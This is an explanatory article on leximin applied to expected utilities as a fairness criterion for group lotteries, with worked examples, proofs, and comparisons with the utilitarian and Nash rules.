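# Leximin on expected utilities as a fairness criterion for choosing lotteries

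## What is being compared when a group chooses a lottery?

Leximin on expected utilities is a criterion for choosing fairly among lotteries. It applies when the members of a group rank the possible outcomes differently and the group may pick an outcome at random, with chosen probabilities, instead of settling on one directly. By this criterion, the fairest lottery is the one under which the member who can expect to do worst does as well as possible. If lotteries tie, the second-lowest expectation decides, then the third-lowest, and so on. The criterion belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Economists and computer scientists have applied it to problems such as scheduling club meetings and dividing a city's budget.

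The criterion compares lists of numbers, one per person. What it can and cannot do depends mostly on where those numbers come from.

### Agents, outcomes and lotteries

The model has a finite set of agents and a finite set of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. An outcome covers everything in the decision that the agents care about, so it could be a single restaurant or a full assignment of flats to families. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Choosing an outcome outright is the special case in which that outcome has probability one, so a group that allows lotteries can still choose any single outcome.

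The smallest interesting case has two agents and two outcomes, where Ana prefers *a* and Ben prefers *b*. *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation* (Aziz, 2020) opens with this case and notes that choosing either outcome with certainty is unfair to one of them.

Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use chance, ties the unfairness to two conditions. Anonymity requires that the choice not depend on who holds which preference, and neutrality requires that it not depend on what the outcomes are called. Suppose a rule without lotteries picks *a*. If Ana and Ben exchange preferences, the rule must still pick *a* by anonymity. But exchanging the names of the two outcomes instead would produce the same new situation, so by neutrality the rule must pick *b*. No single outcome can therefore satisfy both conditions, but a fair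 coin toss between the two does.

Indivisible goods raise the same difficulty. If there are two items to hand out, one that both agents want and one useless to both, one agent will envy the other unless, as Aziz points out, they draw lots or take turns. Groups of people can be indivisible too. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, consider an event with limited room and groups of friends who will come only if the organisers admit the whole group.

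Groups used lotteries long before there was a theory of them. Athens, for example, chose officials by lot. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) quote the economist Richard Zeckhauser's 1969 warning that "unattractive social choices may result whenever lotteries are not allowed to compete". They also concede that many people would see a lottery for the American presidency as a failure of democracy. A lottery is much easier to accept when coworkers use it to pick a lunch place every day, because the results tend to even out over many draws.

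The mathematics also applies without a random draw. A probability of one half can stand for half of the available time, half of a budget, or every second time the group faces the choice. A radio station that plays two kinds of music can split its airtime equally between them instead of tossing a coin to choose one permanently. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) take this reading as central in *Fair mixing*. In their examples, a club spreads its weekly meetings over several time slots, and a public broadcaster divides its hours between languages.

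The time-share reading assumes that having an outcome half the time is worth half as much as having it all the time. That seems about right for music, but it may be quite wrong for a library, because half the money might pay for a building but no books.

### Where the numbers come from

An agent's ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine how well the agent can expect to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two gambles. The first gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, with an average of 3, and the second gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. If the numbers record only the order of preference, the 5 can be replaced with 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it higher than the first's.

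In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this by using an agent's choices between gambles to measure utility. In the encyclopedia's example, an agent choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is scored 0 and Cardiff 1. To score Bangkok, we find the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the agent likes exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives Cardiff a probability of 3/4, Bangkok scores 3/4. The gamble's expected utility, meaning the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities, is then 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok's score.

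Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that scores of this kind exist for every agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, the comparisons never run in a circle. Third, if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the agent's preference between them. People in experiments sometimes violate these conditions, most often the last, but agents in the model always satisfy them.

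The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Scoring Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 would put Bangkok at 4, and every choice between lotteries would be the same. The new score is four times the old one plus one. In general, one can multiply an agent's utilities by any positive number and add any constant without changing these choices, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The conversion preserves the ratios between differences. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

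An agent's utilities already reflect their attitude to risk. Someone who hates gambling will demand a higher chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, and that alone raises Bangkok's score. The score therefore can't show how much of Bangkok's value comes from liking Bangkok and how much from disliking the gamble. So once the utilities are right, there is no further discount for risk to apply.

The other consequence is that the numbers don't measure how one person's utility compares with another's. Two travellers might agree on the ranking and on the three quarters, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. Leximin, like any criterion that compares Ana's expected utility with Ben's, therefore also requires a decision about how to put their utilities on a common scale.

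Brandt doubts that people usually know their own preferences over all lotteries, and suspects that when they do assign utilities, the numbers are partly arbitrary. Some theorists avoid expected utilities for this reason. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) applies an older model of individual decisions to social choice. In this model, an agent judges a lottery by a quantile, such as the median result, so only the order of the outcomes matters.

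### The expected-utility vector

If the scale is set so that Ana and Ben each get utility 1 from their preferred outcome and 0 from the other, outcome *a* is worth (1, 0), with Ana's utility written first, and outcome *b* is worth (0, 1). The economist Peter Diamond used this pair in a 1967 criticism of utilitarianism, and Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) revisit it in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*.

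If a lottery selects *a* with probability *p*, Ana's expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and Ben's is 1 − *p*. The lottery's expected-utility vector, the list of every agent's expected utility, is therefore (*p*, 1 − *p*). A fair coin gives (0.5, 0.5), and a coin weighted seven to three in Ana's favour gives (0.7, 0.3). On a graph with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other, the two outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the lotteries fill in the straight line between them as *p* runs from 0 to 1.

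The same holds for any number of agents and outcomes. If a preliminary draw selects lottery *x* with probability *λ* and lottery *y* otherwise, the whole procedure is itself a lottery over the original outcomes. Because an expectation is a weighted average, each agent's expected utility from the procedure is *λ* times their expected utility under *x* plus (1 − *λ*) times their expected utility under *y*. So if a group can reach two vectors of expected utilities, it can reach every point on the line segment between them. A set with this property is convex. The feasible set, meaning all the vectors that some lottery achieves, is the smallest convex set that contains the vectors of the sure outcomes.

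Adding a third outcome, *c*, worth 0.6 to each agent, expands the feasible set from a line to a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). Both agents are better off with *c* than with a fair coin between *a* and *b*. If *c* were worth only 0.4 to each, it would lie below the line, and the coin would be better for both.

This is the idea behind Pareto efficiency. A lottery is Pareto efficient if no other lottery is better for someone and worse for no one. Whether it is efficient therefore depends on which alternatives the group considers. The version of *c* worth 0.4 is efficient if the only alternatives are *a* and *b*, because moving to either of them hurts somebody, but it is not efficient if the group can also choose mixtures of *a* and *b*.

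Endriss (2010) notes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that the test does not compare one person's utility with another's, so it works before people have agreed on a common scale. But it settles little. With only *a* and *b* available, every lottery between them is efficient, including the one that gives Ana everything.

The vector also omits whether the agents win together or at each other's expense. Suppose there are two more outcomes, one worth (1, 1), in which both agents get what they want, and one worth (0, 0), in which neither does. An even chance of each has the vector (0.5, 0.5), the same as the coin flip between *a* and *b*. Ana and Ben win or lose together in this new lottery, while the coin flip between *a* and *b* always produces one winner and one loser. A criterion that uses only expected-utility vectors must treat the two lotteries as equally good.

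### Likes, dislikes and the moment of judgment

Much of the theory uses a simpler kind of preference, called dichotomous, in which each agent either likes or dislikes each outcome. *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003) studies lotteries in this setting. A liked outcome counts as 1 and a disliked one as 0, so an agent's expected utility is the probability of getting an outcome the agent likes, or the share of time spent with one. Nobody needs to ask agents about gambles, because no outcome falls between 0 and 1. It is still a substantive assumption that a ten per cent chance matters as much to one agent as to another.

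Suppose a club with five members must choose one of four evenings, and each member can attend only some of them. In the table, 1 marks an evening the member can attend, and the last two columns give each member's chance of attending under two lotteries.

| Member | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Even chance of Tue or Wed | Even chance of Mon or Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
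| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Switching from one evening to another always makes some member worse off. Moving from Tuesday to Monday, for instance, helps members 2 and 5 but shuts out member 3. The lottery between Monday and Thursday, however, is better than the one between Tuesday and Wednesday, because it is just as good for the first four members and better for the fifth.

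Economists judge a lottery ex ante by expectations before the draw, and ex post by the outcome after it. The lottery between Tuesday and Wednesday is inefficient ex ante but efficient ex post, because whichever evening comes up, no other evening would be better for someone and worse for nobody. A lottery that is efficient ex ante is always efficient ex post, because if it put weight on an outcome that another outcome improved on in this sense, shifting that weight to the better outcome would improve the lottery. Aziz and colleagues give an example with the same pattern as the club's, and credit Duddy with a 2015 proof that every lottery that is efficient ex post is also efficient ex ante when there are three outcomes or fewer, or four agents or fewer. A group that randomises among reasonable-looking options may therefore miss a lottery that is better for some members and worse for none, and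 may not notice this problem in small cases.

Fairness can also be judged before or after the coin toss. Ana and Ben's expected utilities are (0.5, 0.5) before the toss, and their utilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1) after it. Leximin on expected utilities uses the vector from before the toss, but whether fairness should be judged at that point is disputed. The question matters much less under time-sharing, because each agent actually ends up with half.

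### Ranking lotteries and selecting one

A group could use social choice theory to rank all the lotteries, or only to choose one. Endriss defines a social welfare ordering as a transitive ranking of utility vectors that can compare any two of them. Leximin is such an ordering. A ranking is anonymous if swapping utilities between agents doesn't change a vector's position, so (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) tie.

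A group that can rank lotteries can choose one by taking the best, if a best one exists. But a procedure for choosing a lottery may not provide a ranking. Random Priority, for example, puts the agents in a random order and lets each in turn strike out all but their favourites among the outcomes that remain. For Ana and Ben this amounts to a fair coin, but it does not rank a coin weighted seven to three against one weighted nine to one. Aziz and colleagues point out that the lotteries Random Priority produces do not maximise any social welfare ordering.

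Whether a group needs a selection or a comparison depends on its problem. A club that can adopt any timetable it likes needs only a selection. A city council that must choose between the current arrangement and one proposed reform needs a way to compare two lotteries, even when neither is close to ideal.

Requiring a group only to choose a lottery, rather than rank them all, also makes some theoretical obstacles easier to get around. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of attractive conditions. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey describe requiring only a choice as one of the main ways around this result that later theorists explored. Leximin on expected utilities uses information that Arrow's rankings lack, namely utilities on a common scale. With that information, the leximin order can rank all the utility vectors,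 and the leximin rule can choose a lottery whose vector comes first.

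## How does leximin rank lotteries?

To compare two lotteries by leximin, we sort each lottery's expected utilities in increasing order and read the two lists from the left. At the first place where they differ, the lottery with the larger number is better. If the lists are identical, the lotteries tie.

Suppose lottery *x* gives three agents expected utilities of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and lottery *y* gives them (0.2, 0.4, 1). Leximin sorts each list from lowest to highest, which gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) for *x* and (0.2, 0.4, 1) for *y*. The first entries are equal, so leximin compares the second entries and ranks *x* higher because 0.5 is greater than 0.4. The comparison stops there, so agent 3's maximum utility of 1 under *y* makes no difference. Leximin also ignores which agent receives each utility, so the first entries tie even though the 0.2 belongs to agent 2 under *x* and to agent 1 under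 *y*.

Hartman and colleagues give the definition in symbols. Write *u*(*k*) for the *k*-th smallest entry of a vector *u*, counting repetitions. Then *u* beats *v* if, for some *k*, *u*(*k*) > *v*(*k*) and *u*(*i*) = *v*(*i*) for every *i* < *k*. A lottery is leximin-optimal if no other lottery's vector beats its own.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, build their definition from a much less attractive rule, the lexicographic dictatorship. That rule fixes a hierarchy of persons in advance. The first person's preference decides, the second person's counts only if the first is indifferent, and so on down the line. Leximin follows the same procedure with positions in place of persons, so the lowest position decides first, whoever happens to occupy it.

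Leximin depends on which entries are larger, not on how much larger they are. Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that we could rank two vectors without knowing any of the numbers in them. We only need to know whether each entry of one vector is larger than, smaller than or equal to each entry of the other. For example, squaring every entry of two non-negative vectors doesn't change their ranking.

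With lotteries, however, this freedom applies only after we have calculated the expectations. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben could toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1), or take an outcome worth 0.6 to each. Leximin ranks the sure outcome higher because it gives each agent an expected utility of 0.6, while the coin gives each 0.5. If we square the utilities of the outcomes before averaging, the sure outcome falls to 0.36 for each agent while the coin stays at 0.5, and the ranking reverses. So although leximin uses little of the information in the vectors of expected utilities, we need the full von Neumann–Morgenstern scale to calculate them.

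### Ties that maximin leaves unbroken

Maximin stops after the lowest entry. In the following example, that is too early.

| Agent | *a* | *b* | *c* | Half *a*, half *c* | Half *a*, half *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The lowest entry is 1/2 under both lotteries, so maximin ranks them equal. The lottery between *a* and *b* is better for agent 3 and worse for no one. Leximin ranks it higher because its sorted list, (1/2, 1/2, 1), has a larger third entry than the other lottery's list, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

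Maximin allows every lottery here that gives *a* probability 1/2. Agent 1's expected utility is the probability of *a*, and agent 2's is the probability of anything else. These add up to one, so the lower of the two is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only if *a* has probability 1/2. Agent 3 then gets 1/2 plus the probability of *b*, so any split of the remaining probability between *b* and *c* leaves the lowest expected utility at 1/2. Leximin gives all of the remaining probability to *b* because that maximizes agent 3's expected utility.

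Crossing out *c* because *b* is at least as good for everybody works here, but that approach doesn't always work. Suppose the club from the earlier table has a sixth member who cannot attend on any evening. The lowest chance of attending is now zero under every lottery, so maximin ranks all lotteries equal, including the inefficient lottery between Tuesday and Wednesday and the better one between Monday and Thursday. No evening can be crossed out, because none is worse than another in the way that *c* is worse than *b*. The sixth member's zero appears in every list, so leximin compares the lotteries by the remaining chances. Aziz and colleagues exclude agents who dislike everything from their model, because such agents play no role in any of the rules they study.

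Moulin gives a less artificial example. A town must choose a site along a road for a waste dump, and everyone wants to live as far from it as possible. If people live all along the road, someone will live right next to the dump wherever it goes, so the lowest utility is zero at every site. Maximin therefore ranks all the sites equally, while leximin selects the site where the fewest people live.

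The mistake in the table cannot happen with leximin. Suppose vector *u* gives every agent at least as much as *v*, and gives some agent more. When both vectors are sorted from lowest to highest, each entry of *u* is at least as large as the corresponding entry of *v*. The entries of *u* also have a larger sum, so the sorted lists must differ somewhere, and at the first difference *u* has the larger number. Leximin therefore ranks *u* above *v*, so a leximin-best lottery is always Pareto efficient. Maximin never ranks *v* strictly above *u* either, but it may rank them equally. Endriss describes leximin as a refinement of maximin, meaning that whenever maximin ranks one vector strictly above another, leximin does too.

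Efficiency sometimes requires less equality, and leximin allows any inequality that doesn't hurt those who are worse off. In the table, the lottery that leximin selects is less equal than the one it rejects. Endriss (2008), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, gives an example in which two people divide a piano, a vase, a carpet and a lawn-mower. The first cares only about the piano, which is worth 10 to her, and the second values each item at 5. They can be equal, with 10 each, only if she gets the piano and one item she has no use for. Under leximin, he gets that item instead, so her utility is still 10 and his is 15.

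### Existence and uniqueness of the best vector

Leximin can rank a set of lotteries without any of them coming first. Suppose Ana and Ben may use any coin that gives Ana's favourite a probability below 1/2. The lower of their two expected utilities can come as close to 1/2 as they like without reaching it, so whichever coin they choose, another permitted coin is better.

This can't happen when the group may use every lottery over a finite set of outcomes. The feasible set is then compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, prove that every non-empty compact set has a leximin-best vector. A small change in a vector changes its *k*-th smallest entry only slightly, and any quantity with this property reaches its maximum on a non-empty compact set. So some feasible vectors attain the highest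 possible lowest entry. Those vectors also form a compact set, and some of them attain the highest possible second-lowest entry. After one such step for each agent, only the leximin-best vectors remain.

If the set is also convex, as it is with lotteries, only one vector is leximin-best. To prove this, suppose two different vectors *u* and *v* were both leximin-best. Their average, *w*, would then be feasible too.

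Any agent who gets the same amount in *u* and *v* also gets that amount in *w*. Let *m* be the lowest amount that any of the other agents gets in *u* or *v*, and suppose one of them gets *m* in *u* (if this happens only in *v*, swap the names). Each of these other agents gets at least *m* in both vectors, and different amounts in the two, so the average they get in *w* is above *m*. Sorted from lowest to highest, *u* and *w* therefore agree until *u* has an *m* where *w* has something larger. So *w* beats *u*, which contradicts the assumption that *u* was best.

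For instance, (0.2, 0.4, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) tie under leximin, which ranks their average, (0.2, 0.55, 0.55), above both. Without lotteries, the average might not be available, and the two vectors could remain tied. Ana and Ben's two sure outcomes tie in the same way, and allowing a coin flip between them produces a single best vector.

Leximin selects a unique vector of expected utilities, but more than one lottery can produce it. If the fifth and sixth members leave the club, each evening suits exactly two of the four members who remain. Their chances of attending then add up to two under any lottery, so the lowest chance is at most 1/2. An even chance of Tuesday or Wednesday gives every member 1/2, and so does an even chance of Monday or Thursday. Both lotteries are therefore leximin-best, as is any mixture of the two. They differ in who meets whom, but if the members care about that,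 the utilities should already include it. Within the model, the group can choose among these lotteries on other grounds, such as which is easier to organise.

A proposed answer can also be tested by hand, because in a leximin-best vector no agent can gain except at the expense of someone who is no better off. Suppose instead that moving to another lottery would raise agent *i* and lower only people who have more than *i*. Mixing in a little of that lottery would raise *i* while keeping those people above *i*'s old level. No one at or below that level would lose, so the mixture would be a leximin improvement. Abernethy and colleagues note that engineers used this property early on to share bandwidth in computer networks without letting a few connections take most of it. In the three-agent example, (1/2, 1/2, 1) passes the test because agent 3 already has the maximum, and agents 1 and 2 can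 gain only at each other's expense.

### Small changes that reverse the ranking

Suppose one outcome gives two agents utilities of (1, 1) and another gives them (0, 0). A lottery that selects the first with probability 1/*k*, and the second otherwise, gives them expected utilities of (1/*k*, 1/*k*). Leximin ranks this above (0, 1) for every *k*, because its lowest value, 1/*k*, is more than zero. As *k* grows, the vectors approach (0, 0), which leximin ranks below (0, 1).

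Leximin is not continuous. An order is continuous if a limit of vectors that are each at least as good as *v* is itself at least as good as *v*, and likewise for vectors that are at most as good. If a good result has utility 1 and any other result has utility 0, leximin ranks the expected utilities (1/*k*, 1/*k*) above (0, 1) for every positive integer *k*. As *k* grows, these vectors approach (0, 0), which leximin ranks below (0, 1). The example also shows how strictly leximin prioritizes the worst-off agent. With *k* at one million, it ranks a one-in-a-million chance of a good result for each agent above a certain good result for the second agent and none for the first.

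Maximin is continuous. Like leximin, it ranks (1/*k*, 1/*k*) above (0, 1), but it ranks (0, 0) and (0, 1) equal, so the ranking does not reverse in the limit. Leximin is discontinuous because it breaks maximin's ties by comparing the later entries, which it ignores whenever the lowest entries differ, however slightly.

The same example violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that if a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Here (0, 1) ranks between (1, 1) and (0, 0), but a mixture of those two is better than (0, 1) if it gives (1, 1) any positive weight and worse otherwise. So the group's leximin ranking of lotteries can violate the conditions for expected utility even when each agent's preferences satisfy them.

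A small change in utilities can also change the chosen lottery abruptly. Suppose the group has only two outcomes, one worth (0, 1) and the other worth (0.001, 0.001). Leximin selects the second with certainty, because any weight on the first would lower the expected utility of agent 1, which is never above agent 2's. If agent 1's true utility from the second outcome is 0 instead of 0.001, leximin selects the first outcome. An error of one thousandth in agent 1's utility therefore reduces agent 2's utility from 1 to 0.001. This seems to me more serious than the failure of continuity in the abstract, since nobody measures utilities to three decimal places.

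 As Abernethy and colleagues report, two earlier groups of researchers criticised leximin as a fairness standard for instability of this kind.

Errors in the calculation do less harm than errors in the utilities. Abernethy and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is built from finitely many points, as it is here, a precise enough calculation brings every entry of the sorted vector close to its leximin level or above it. Some convex sets with curved boundaries lack this guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes about someone's utility, because it assumes a fixed feasible set and those mistakes change the set.

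### No single score

The utilitarian rule ranks utility vectors by the sum of their entries, and the Nash rule ranks them by the product. No real-valued function, even a discontinuous one, can reproduce the leximin ranking. Endriss presents a proof for two agents, following a 1988 textbook by Moulin.

Suppose there were such a function, *W*, with a higher value for every better vector. For each number *x* between 1 and 2, compare (*x*, 3) with (*x*, 4). The second is better, so *W* gives it a higher value. Call the interval between the two values the gap at *x*. If *y* is larger than *x*, then (*y*, 3) is better than (*x*, 4), because its lowest entry is higher. The gap at *y* therefore lies entirely above the gap at *x*, so no two gaps overlap.

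All these gaps have to fit between *W*(1, 3) and *W*(2, 4), which are a finite distance apart, so only finitely many can be larger than 1/10, only finitely many can be larger than 1/100, and so on. We could therefore list all the gaps in a sequence, starting with those larger than 1/10. But there is one gap for every real number between 1 and 2, and no sequence can contain all of those numbers, so *W* cannot exist.

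The lowest entry alone comes closest to serving as a score, since a vector with a higher lowest entry is always leximin-better. It fails only when two vectors have the same lowest entry but leximin ranks one above the other. Other scores approximate the leximin order. Endriss describes one that multiplies the lowest entry by 1, the second-lowest by a small number *α*, the third-lowest by *α*², and so on, and adds the results. With *α* = 0.1, the vector (0.3, 0.3) scores 0.33 and (0.2, 1) scores 0.3, which matches leximin. But (0.25, 0.25) scores only 0.275, although leximin also ranks it above (0.2, 1). A smaller *α* ranks this pair correctly but misranks some other pair whose lowest entries are closer together.

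Rounding expected utilities to two decimal places removes the difficulty. For two agents with utilities between 0 and 1, an *α* of 0.001 then ranks every pair correctly, because the second entry cannot outweigh a difference of 0.01 in the first. Without rounding, the usual methods for finding a leximin lottery maximise one entry at a time.

### The lowest expectation and the expected lowest

To apply leximin to expected utilities, we first average each person's utility over the outcomes, using the lottery's probabilities, and then find the lowest average. Reversing the order gives a different criterion, in which we find the utility of the worst-off person in each outcome and then average those utilities using the same probabilities.

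Leximin ranks Ana and Ben's fair coin above a sure outcome worth 0.4 to each, because the coin gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. But one of them gets 0 however the coin lands, so the expected lowest utility is 0 for the coin and 0.4 for the sure outcome. Ranking by expected lowest utility would therefore favor the sure outcome, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the coin.

*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) studies the same two criteria for choosing where to put a facility, with costs in place of utilities. The criteria are then the worst expected cost and the expected worst cost. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a road one kilometre long, and each person's cost is their distance from the facility. If a coin flip decides which end gets the facility, each person's expected cost is half a kilometre, the same as if it stood in the middle. The worst expected cost is therefore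 the same in both cases, but the expected worst cost is one kilometre with the coin flip and half a kilometre with the midpoint.

The expected lowest utility is never higher than the lowest expected utility, because in each outcome the worst-off agent gets no more than any other agent. The two are equal only if the same agent is worst off, or tied for worst off, in every outcome the lottery might select. Ranking lotteries by expected lowest utility also gives a group no reason to randomise, because a lottery's score is then an average of its outcomes' scores and can't exceed the best of them.

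### From Rawls to Sen

In 1968, the philosopher John Rawls taught a course on social justice at Harvard with the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011) traces what followed. At the time, Rawls had a manuscript of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Sen was writing *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Rawls's book defends the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the focus on the worst-off person to Rawls and to a 1966 work by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm.

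Sen turned the idea into a rule for ranking lists of utilities and added the lexical step to break ties. In "Rawls versus Bentham" (1974), he applied the rule to dividing a cake among any number of people and compared it with maximin and with maximising the sum of utilities. The name "leximin" comes from a 1976 paper of his. Rawls's book also has a lexical version of the difference principle, which gives priority to the second-worst-off when nothing more can be done for the worst-off. Game theorists had independently used the same order. Abernethy and colleagues find it in Melvin Dresher's 1961 equilibrium concept and David Schmeidler's 1969 method for dividing the gains from cooperation.

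Leximin on expected utilities differs from Rawls's difference principle, although people often call leximin "Rawlsian". The difference principle concerns primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims, whereas leximin compares utilities. Sen acknowledged this difference in print in 1979, and Rawls had little sympathy for comparing people's utilities. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) adds that Rawls meant to give priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off. Sen's cake example also involved no chance. Leximin on expected utilities therefore replaces primary goods with utilities, groups with individuals, and what people get with what they can expect, so a defence of the difference principle doesn't automatically apply to it.

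In the 1976 paper, Sen also considered leximin a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests, but not disagreements about what ought to be done. A club member who can't come on Tuesdays has an interest at stake, whereas a citizen who thinks a policy is unjust to other people is making a judgment. The strength of the citizen's disapproval doesn't measure how badly off the citizen would be under the policy.

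## How do its choices differ from those of the utilitarian and Nash rules?

Suppose five agents like only outcome *a* and a sixth agent likes only outcome *b*. If *a* has probability *p*, each of the five has expected utility *p* and the sixth has 1 − *p*. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of expected utilities, picks *a* for certain. The Nash rule, which maximises their product, gives *a* a probability of 5/6. Leximin gives it 1/2.

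The utilitarian sum is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which rises with *p*, so it is largest at *p* = 1. The Nash product is *p*⁵(1 − *p*). Its derivative, *p*⁴(5 − 6*p*), is positive below 5/6 and negative above it, so the product peaks at *p* = 5/6. Leximin first maximizes the lowest expected utility, which is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at *p* = 1/2.

| Rule | Probability of *a* | Each of the five | The sixth agent | Sum | Product |
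|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.33 | 0.067 |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.016 |

The size of the majority does not affect the leximin calculation. As Moulin (2024) writes in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, "numbers do not matter!" With fifty agents on *a*'s side instead of five, the Nash rule would raise the probability of *a* to 50/51, while leximin would leave it at 1/2.

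Under leximin, an agent's chance of getting a preferred outcome depends on whether the agents who want something else agree with one another. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three agents. Agent 1 likes only *a*, and the other two like only *b*, so leximin gives *a* and *b* a probability of 1/2 each. If agent 3 switches from *b* to a third outcome, *c*, leximin gives each of the three outcomes 1/3. Agent 1's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because the other two agents, who never liked *a*, no longer agree with each other. Under the Nash rule, agent 1's chance is 1/3 in both cases.

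### Why the utilitarian rule never needs a lottery

Write *x*(*s*) for the probability of outcome *s*, and *u*ᵢ(*s*) for agent *i*'s utility from it. The sum of expected utilities is

Σᵢ Σₛ *x*(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*s*) = Σₛ *x*(*s*) [Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*s*)].

The bracket on the right is the total utility of outcome *s*, so a lottery's score is a weighted average of the totals of its outcomes. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so choosing the outcome with the largest total for certain scores at least as high as any lottery. Hartman and colleagues state this as a lemma, and it holds for any utilities, not only zeros and ones.

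A lottery can still tie for best, but only if every outcome it might select has the largest total utility. For Ana and Ben, every lottery between their two favourites has a total expected utility of 1, so the utilitarian criterion ranks a fair coin equal to choosing Ana's favourite for certain. Aziz and colleagues break such ties by giving the tied outcomes equal probability, which produces a fair coin here. One more supporter for Ana's favourite would then raise its probability from 1/2 to 1.

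If the lottery stands for shares of a budget, the utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to one project unless there is a tie. In *Funding Public Projects* (2020), Brandl, Brandt and colleagues consider an Italian programme that lets each taxpayer direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to one non-profit organisation. In 2017, more than 10 million people took part and directed over 300 million euros. Suppose taxpayers could instead list every organisation they approve of, and the state divided the money to maximise the sum, over all taxpayers, of the amount going to organisations each had listed. All the money would go to the organisation that appeared on the most lists.

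With like-or-dislike preferences, the Nash rule and leximin both randomize whenever no single outcome pleases everyone. If we pick one liked outcome for each of the *n* agents and draw one of these *n* picks uniformly at random, every agent has an expected utility of at least 1/*n*. The product of the expected utilities and the lowest expected utility are then both positive. A sure outcome that somebody dislikes makes both zero, so neither rule can select it.

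When utilities can fall between 0 and 1, a compromise outcome may make the lottery unnecessary. If Ana and Ben can also have an outcome worth 0.6 to each, all three rules choose it with certainty. If it is worth only 0.4 to each, leximin and the Nash rule both choose the fair coin, the Nash rule because the product of expected utilities is 0.25 for the coin and 0.16 for the compromise.

These differences come from how each rule ranks the average of two tied vectors. Under the utilitarian rule, tied vectors have the same sum, and so does their average, so mixing gains nothing. Under the Nash rule, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) tie with a product of 0.16, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a product of 0.25. Leximin also ranks the average of two different tied vectors above both of them.

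### Total gains, proportional gains and positions

Suppose a change of lottery raises one agent's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers another's from 0.8 to 0.4. The sum falls by 0.3, so the utilitarian criterion ranks the new lottery lower. The product stays at 0.08, so the Nash criterion ranks the two lotteries equally. Leximin ranks the new lottery higher because the lowest expected utility has risen.

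The utilitarian criterion adds up absolute gains and losses, regardless of who has them. The Nash criterion compares proportional changes, so doubling one agent's expected utility exactly offsets halving another's, wherever the two agents started. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten leaves these proportions the same, so the Nash rule, unlike the utilitarian and leximin rules, doesn't depend on the unit in which each agent's utility is measured.

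A simple test identifies the Nash rule's choice. Let *u* be the vector it selects and *v* any other feasible vector. If we move a small distance from *u* towards *v*, the logarithm of the product changes at a rate of

Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)/*u*ᵢ,

which is the sum of the agents' proportional gains. At the maximum, this can't be positive. Aziz and colleagues derive most of the rule's fairness properties from this inequality.

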